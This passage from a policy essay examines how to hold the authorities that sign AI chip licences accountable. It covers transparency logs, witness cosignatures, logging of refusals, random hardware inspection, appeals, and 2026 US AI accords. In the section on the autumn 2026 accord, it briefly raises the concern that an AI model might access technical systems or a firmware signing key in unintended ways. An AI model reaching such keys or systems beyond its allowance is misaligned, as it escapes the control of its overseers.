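These checks work only if everyone has the same root. A dishonest operator could keep two logs, one with the newspaper's licence and one without it, and show the first to the newspaper and the second to everyone else. Both logs would pass every test above. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge this problem but leave the solution outside their specification.

The usual remedy is to have independent computers, called witnesses, countersign each root. transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* explains that a witness signs a new root only after checking that it extends the last one the witness signed. Under *tlog cosignature*, a specification for these countersignatures, users check that enough witnesses have signed before they rely on a proof.

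A chip must require signatures from more than half of the witnesses. Suppose there are 15 witnesses and a chip requires 10 signatures. Two conflicting roots would need a total of 20 signatures, so at least five witnesses would have to sign both, which an honest witness won't do. If the chip required only seven, the operator could show one root to seven honest witnesses and the other root to seven more, and both would pass.

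The witnesses also have to be independent of each other. transparency.dev describes a network of 15 witness devices held by trusted custodians, but one team, TrustFabric, is behind all of them, and the article calls for more operators. The software that counts signatures can also fail. According to Enginsight's *CVE-2026-49834*, a program that checks Sigstore signatures counted log entries instead of separate logs, so one compromised log could satisfy a rule that required several. The developers have fixed the flaw.

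Witnesses check that nobody has altered the log, but they don't read its entries. They would countersign an unaltered log even if it contained many licences issued to smugglers. Somebody else, usually called a monitor, has to look for suspicious entries. transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* warns that people often forget one of the necessary checks because they assume the others have already verified the log.

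Outside auditing of this kind already works at a large scale. *Auditing Key Transparency* (Galicer, Meunier and Lewi) describes how the internet company Cloudflare audits WhatsApp's directory of encryption keys. Cloudflare confirms that each new version of the directory is unique and follows the last one in order, which makes it harder for WhatsApp to show different users different keys.

### Secret grants and silent refusals

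A log can expose a secret operating licence only if chips reject licences that aren't in it. Suppose chips require an inclusion proof and enough witness signatures, and a corrupt official licenses 5,000 smuggled chips. The official has to log the licences for them to work, so a monitor with a list of missing chips can find those licences. A thief who has copied the signing key also has to publish every forged licence in the log.

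This doesn't prevent the first misuse. FOSDEM's *Sigsum detecting rogue signatures through transparency* (2025), a conference talk about software updates, assumes that the attacker already has the signing key and the log server. It aims only to make the attack detectable and sets recovery aside. Laurie and colleagues likewise leave it to others to get a bad certificate revoked or its issuer removed from browsers. If the licensing office is responsible for the misuse, someone else needs the power to stop it.

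The size of the log would be manageable. In the design with a thousand small locks on each of a million chips, five years of licences would make 3.65 trillion entries, but an inclusion proof would need only 42 hashes, or about 1,300 bytes. Giving every lock a circuit to check the proof would be harder. The firmware design seems to suit a log better, since it needs only one licence per chip and a weekly renewal leaves hours for witnesses to sign.

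Owners may object that a public log reveals how many chips they have. A reasonable compromise would be to list each chip's ID number without its owner's name, because a monitor could still check the numbers against a list of stolen chips. If the log contained only hashes of the licences, a monitor couldn't tell which chips the office had licensed.

If every entry in a log of approval signatures had to include the hash of a test report, the log could expose an authority that approved a favoured laboratory's model without testing it. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) presents a prototype that records each step in making a model, from preparing the data to deployment. The prototype would help an authority trace a fine-tuned model back to an approved one. But its design assumes that the people who run and check the log are trustworthy, which is reasonable for a company checking its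 suppliers but unsuitable for checking an authority that runs its own log.

Refusals are harder to expose, because an office that refuses a licence signs nothing. *Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines* (Jamshidi, Nafi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks an AI model's requests to use outside tools. It signs and logs the requests it accepts, and rejects the rest without a signature. An auditor could use that log to find a request the system should have rejected, but not one it rejected wrongly.

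The remedy is to log the request before the office answers it:

1. The chip signs a request for a licence with its identity key, which keeps out fake requests.
2. The owner submits the request to a log that the office doesn't run, and gets a signed receipt with the time.
3. The office has a fixed period, such as three days, to log either a licence or a signed refusal that names the rule it applied.
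4. If the office does neither, anyone can see that the deadline has passed.

In one month, outsiders might count 10,000 requests, 9,700 licences, 250 refusals and 50 requests with no answer. If 40 of those 50 came from one opposition party, the office would have to explain why. Owners could also more easily tell a refusal from a breakdown, because a breakdown such as a fire at the office would leave everyone's requests unanswered.

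### Checking the hardware

A log covers only what the authority signs, so it would not reveal a back door that lets someone stop a chip without using the signing key, or run one without a licence.

Aarne and Petrie doubt that existing commercial security designs are good enough for an international agreement. Manufacturers usually design them quickly and for lower stakes, and buyers can't easily judge how secure they are. Aarne and Petrie prefer open designs that outside experts can examine, and suggest building on existing projects such as OpenTitan, an open-source security chip. Even an open design can contain a hidden, deliberate weakness. For example, people have speculated that the US National Security Agency planted subtle flaws in two encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. Rival states might therefore want to design the parts together and make each other justify every choice.

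Inspectors must then check that the factory followed the design. Aarne and Petrie want someone other than the manufacturer to test every FlexHEG guarantee processor. The chips from each production line would go to randomly chosen test centres. Inspectors would also study a small random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in 1,000, much more closely. They would feed these devices unexpected inputs, try to set off the tamper protection and take detailed images of some of the circuits.

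Suppose an attacker slips 1,000 compromised devices into production. Each has a 0.1% chance of selection and a 99.9% chance of escaping it. The chance that all 1,000 escape is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

Aarne and Petrie give the same 63%, but a footnote mislabels the formula as the chance that inspectors sample none of the compromised devices.

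| Compromised devices | Chance of detection, sampling 1 in 1,000 | Chance of detection, sampling 3 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 3% |
| 100 | 10% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 63% | Nearly 100% |
| 3,000 | 95% | Nearly 100% |

Sampling one device in 1,000 is a fair defence against an attacker who needs thousands of chips to train a model in secret, but it is nearly useless against one who wants to steal a finished model. Aarne and Petrie note that such a theft may take only one compromised device. Sampling more devices helps, but it is expensive if the close study destroys them. At $30,000 per device, sampling one in 1,000 of a million devices costs $30 million, and sampling three in 100 costs $900 million.

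The percentages also depend on inspectors recognising every compromised device they sample. If they recognise only half, the 63% falls to 39%. Baker and colleagues list comparing a scanned chip with its design files as a problem researchers still have to solve. The sample must also be random, because a manufacturer that chose its own samples could leave out compromised ones. Aarne and Petrie would therefore also assign finished devices to customers at random and let independent researchers obtain some to attack.

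They would also publish the inspection procedures. Secrecy would do little good because the most likely attackers are the states in the agreement, which would know the procedures anyway.

### What hardware cannot judge

With all these checks in place, a chip could reliably report which model it ran and how much computing it used, but Chandra and colleagues stress that it could not report whether the result harmed anyone. A model might give a farmer and a poisoner the same answer about pesticides, and the chip would do identical work for both. Aarne and Petrie make a similar point about automatic rules, since misuse often depends on what someone does with a result after the chip produces it.

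People therefore have to judge harm, and they can be wrong. Chandra and colleagues propose treating a finding of harm as a claim that anyone affected can challenge within a set period. A slower, more trusted body would then hear the appeal. The company running the AI agent would deposit a bond in advance, which would go to the people harmed if the finding stood.

They expect this to work best where the outcome is fairly clear, such as whether an electricity grid stayed up, and badly where harm is diffuse, slow or contested. For this reason, they rate content moderation as only a medium fit, even though an online community is a natural group to vote on it.

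A log can prove that the licensing office refused 40 requests from one party, but it can't prove that the reason was political. To prove the reason, investigators need documents and witnesses. Baker and colleagues list whistleblower programmes and staff interviews as ways to verify an AI agreement, and the same methods could reveal that a minister had telephoned the office. Whistleblower programmes need little new technology, but they depend on someone being willing to talk.

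### Reasons, deadlines and appeals

An owner can't effectively contest a decision without knowing the rule behind it. The executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026 asks AI companies to let the government test their most powerful models up to 30 days before release. According to Tech Times' *Trump AI Executive Order Signed* (2026), a classified process determines which models qualify. Before seeing the final text, Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told Engadget that an opaque procedure could let an administration use security as a pretext to block a model for political reasons (Engadget's *Trump signs scaled-back AI cybersecurity order*). The order is less dangerous than his warning might suggest, because it explicitly rules out using the scheme to create mandatory licensing or preclearance (Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order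 seeking voluntary review of new models*, 2026).

There is a decent argument for keeping test questions secret. If the government published them, developers could train models to pass them, and questions about hacking might help hackers. An approval authority could still publish what it tests for and what score counts as a failure, and let an independent reviewer with a security clearance inspect the questions.

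Reasons and deadlines matter most when a decision takes effect before anyone can contest it. For operating licences, the pause and review that Chandra and colleagues favour could work as follows:

1. The office pauses the chips and tells the owner within a day which rule it is applying and on what evidence.
2. The owner has three days to reply.
3. A panel that doesn't answer to the office decides by the tenth day.
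4. Either side can appeal to a court, and the panel's decision applies in the meantime.

Suppose the office wrongly stops ten customers a year, each with 1,000 chips that rent for $2.50 an hour. This would cost those customers $18 million a year if reviews took 30 days, or $6 million if they took ten. If the office had to pay this itself, perhaps from a bond like the one Chandra and colleagues propose for companies, it would have a reason to be quick and careful.

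The law also has to settle what happens if the panel misses its deadline. Restarting the chips protects the newspaper, but it also lets a laboratory finish a dangerous model. If the chips can detect whether a model is being trained or run, the office could let owners run finished models during a review and stop them only from training new ones. This would delay the laboratory with little harm to the newspaper.

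BIS already gives exporters reasons, a chance to reply and a deadline, but it has missed deadlines. Its own head also hears the appeals, and even an honest official would find it hard to review their own decision with an open mind.

An expiry date in the law could make a legislature reconsider the authority's powers every few years. This is simple for an export rule, because companies can ship freely once the rule lapses. Operating licences are harder to handle, because every chip would stop if the law lapsed and the authority stopped signing them. The law would therefore have to make the authority issue permanent licences before it closed, or the designers would have to build in a date after which the chips no longer need a licence.

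Legislators are better placed to review rules than to review thousands of individual refusals. They can also limit what the authority may control. Aarne and Petrie suggest that states write such limits into law or even constitutions, and that enforcement mechanisms go only into specialised AI chips, never into people's phones. In the United States, Congress can already publish licensing records, and the pending AI Overwatch Act would give it a larger role in reviewing changes to export rules. Committees can provide this oversight only if they know what happened, which is another reason to keep a log.

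### The auditing promises of autumn 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of six companies, including Nvidia, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists four layers of checks: internal controls on models, an internal team to test those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee that receives the reports. The Accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding.

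The companies met the administration's AI task force on 3 December and agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They will also "aim" to have the board committee meet by the end of January. They set no deadline for the auditors to finish, as Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

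These commitments don't appear to cover the keys Nvidia uses to sign firmware and certify chips. The passages quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* require controls on the "capabilities and alignment" of models, and the auditor assesses whether those controls work. The companies also promise that their models won't access technical systems in unintended ways. An auditor might therefore ask whether one of Nvidia's AI models could access a signing key, but nothing in those passages would lead the auditor to ask whether an executive could misuse it or whether a government had ordered Nvidia to sign something.

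Nvidia could add an audit of its firmware signing to the auditor's contract without anyone's permission. A useful audit would establish who can approve a signature and how many approvals it needs. It would also compare the signatures made with Nvidia's signing key to the firmware Nvidia has released, since a signature that matches no release could mean that a secret version exists.

Even then, the auditor would work for Nvidia. Kumari, in *US AI accord*, points out that the Accord establishes no common auditor or testing method, so each company can choose its own. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reports that Jay Clayton, who chairs the task force, may let the industry set up its own body for safety and security standards. Common standards would make audits easier to compare, but a body run by the companies would be a weak check on them. The Accord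 also does not commit the government to any audit of BIS.

### A vendor, an export office and a model signer

The table applies these checks to three current holders. No authority yet issues approval signatures that chips enforce, so the model signer in the table is a publisher that signs its own models through Sigstore.

| Check | Nvidia | BIS | Model publisher using Sigstore |
|---|---|---|---|
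| Can outsiders see what it approved? | Partly: anyone with a firmware file can check its signature | Partly, and months late | Yes, in a public log |
| Can they see what it refused? | Only if Nvidia or the customer says so | Congress can, the public usually can't | Nobody needs its permission |
| Can outsiders test the system? | Partly, but Nvidia supplies the values to test against | Not applicable | Yes, the software is open |
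| Must it give reasons by a deadline? | No, unless a contract requires it | Yes, to the applicant, but it has missed deadlines | Not applicable |
| Is there an independent appeal? | Only a court case, usually over a contract | Hardly, because the head of BIS decides | Users can ignore the signature |
| Can legislators intervene? | They can question executives and pass laws | They can also publish records and rewrite its powers | They can pass laws |
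| Overall | Weak | Partial | Good |

Nvidia's poor rating matters less while owners can keep running their chips on old firmware. The same lack of checks would be hard to defend if Nvidia's firmware key also controlled operating licences. BIS rates better, mainly because Congress can examine it, but BIS's biggest weakness is its appeals process.

The publisher scores well partly because it has little power over anyone else. If models needed an authority's signature to run, that authority could copy Sigstore's public log, but it would also need a record of refusals, published criteria and an independent appeal, which a log alone doesn't provide.
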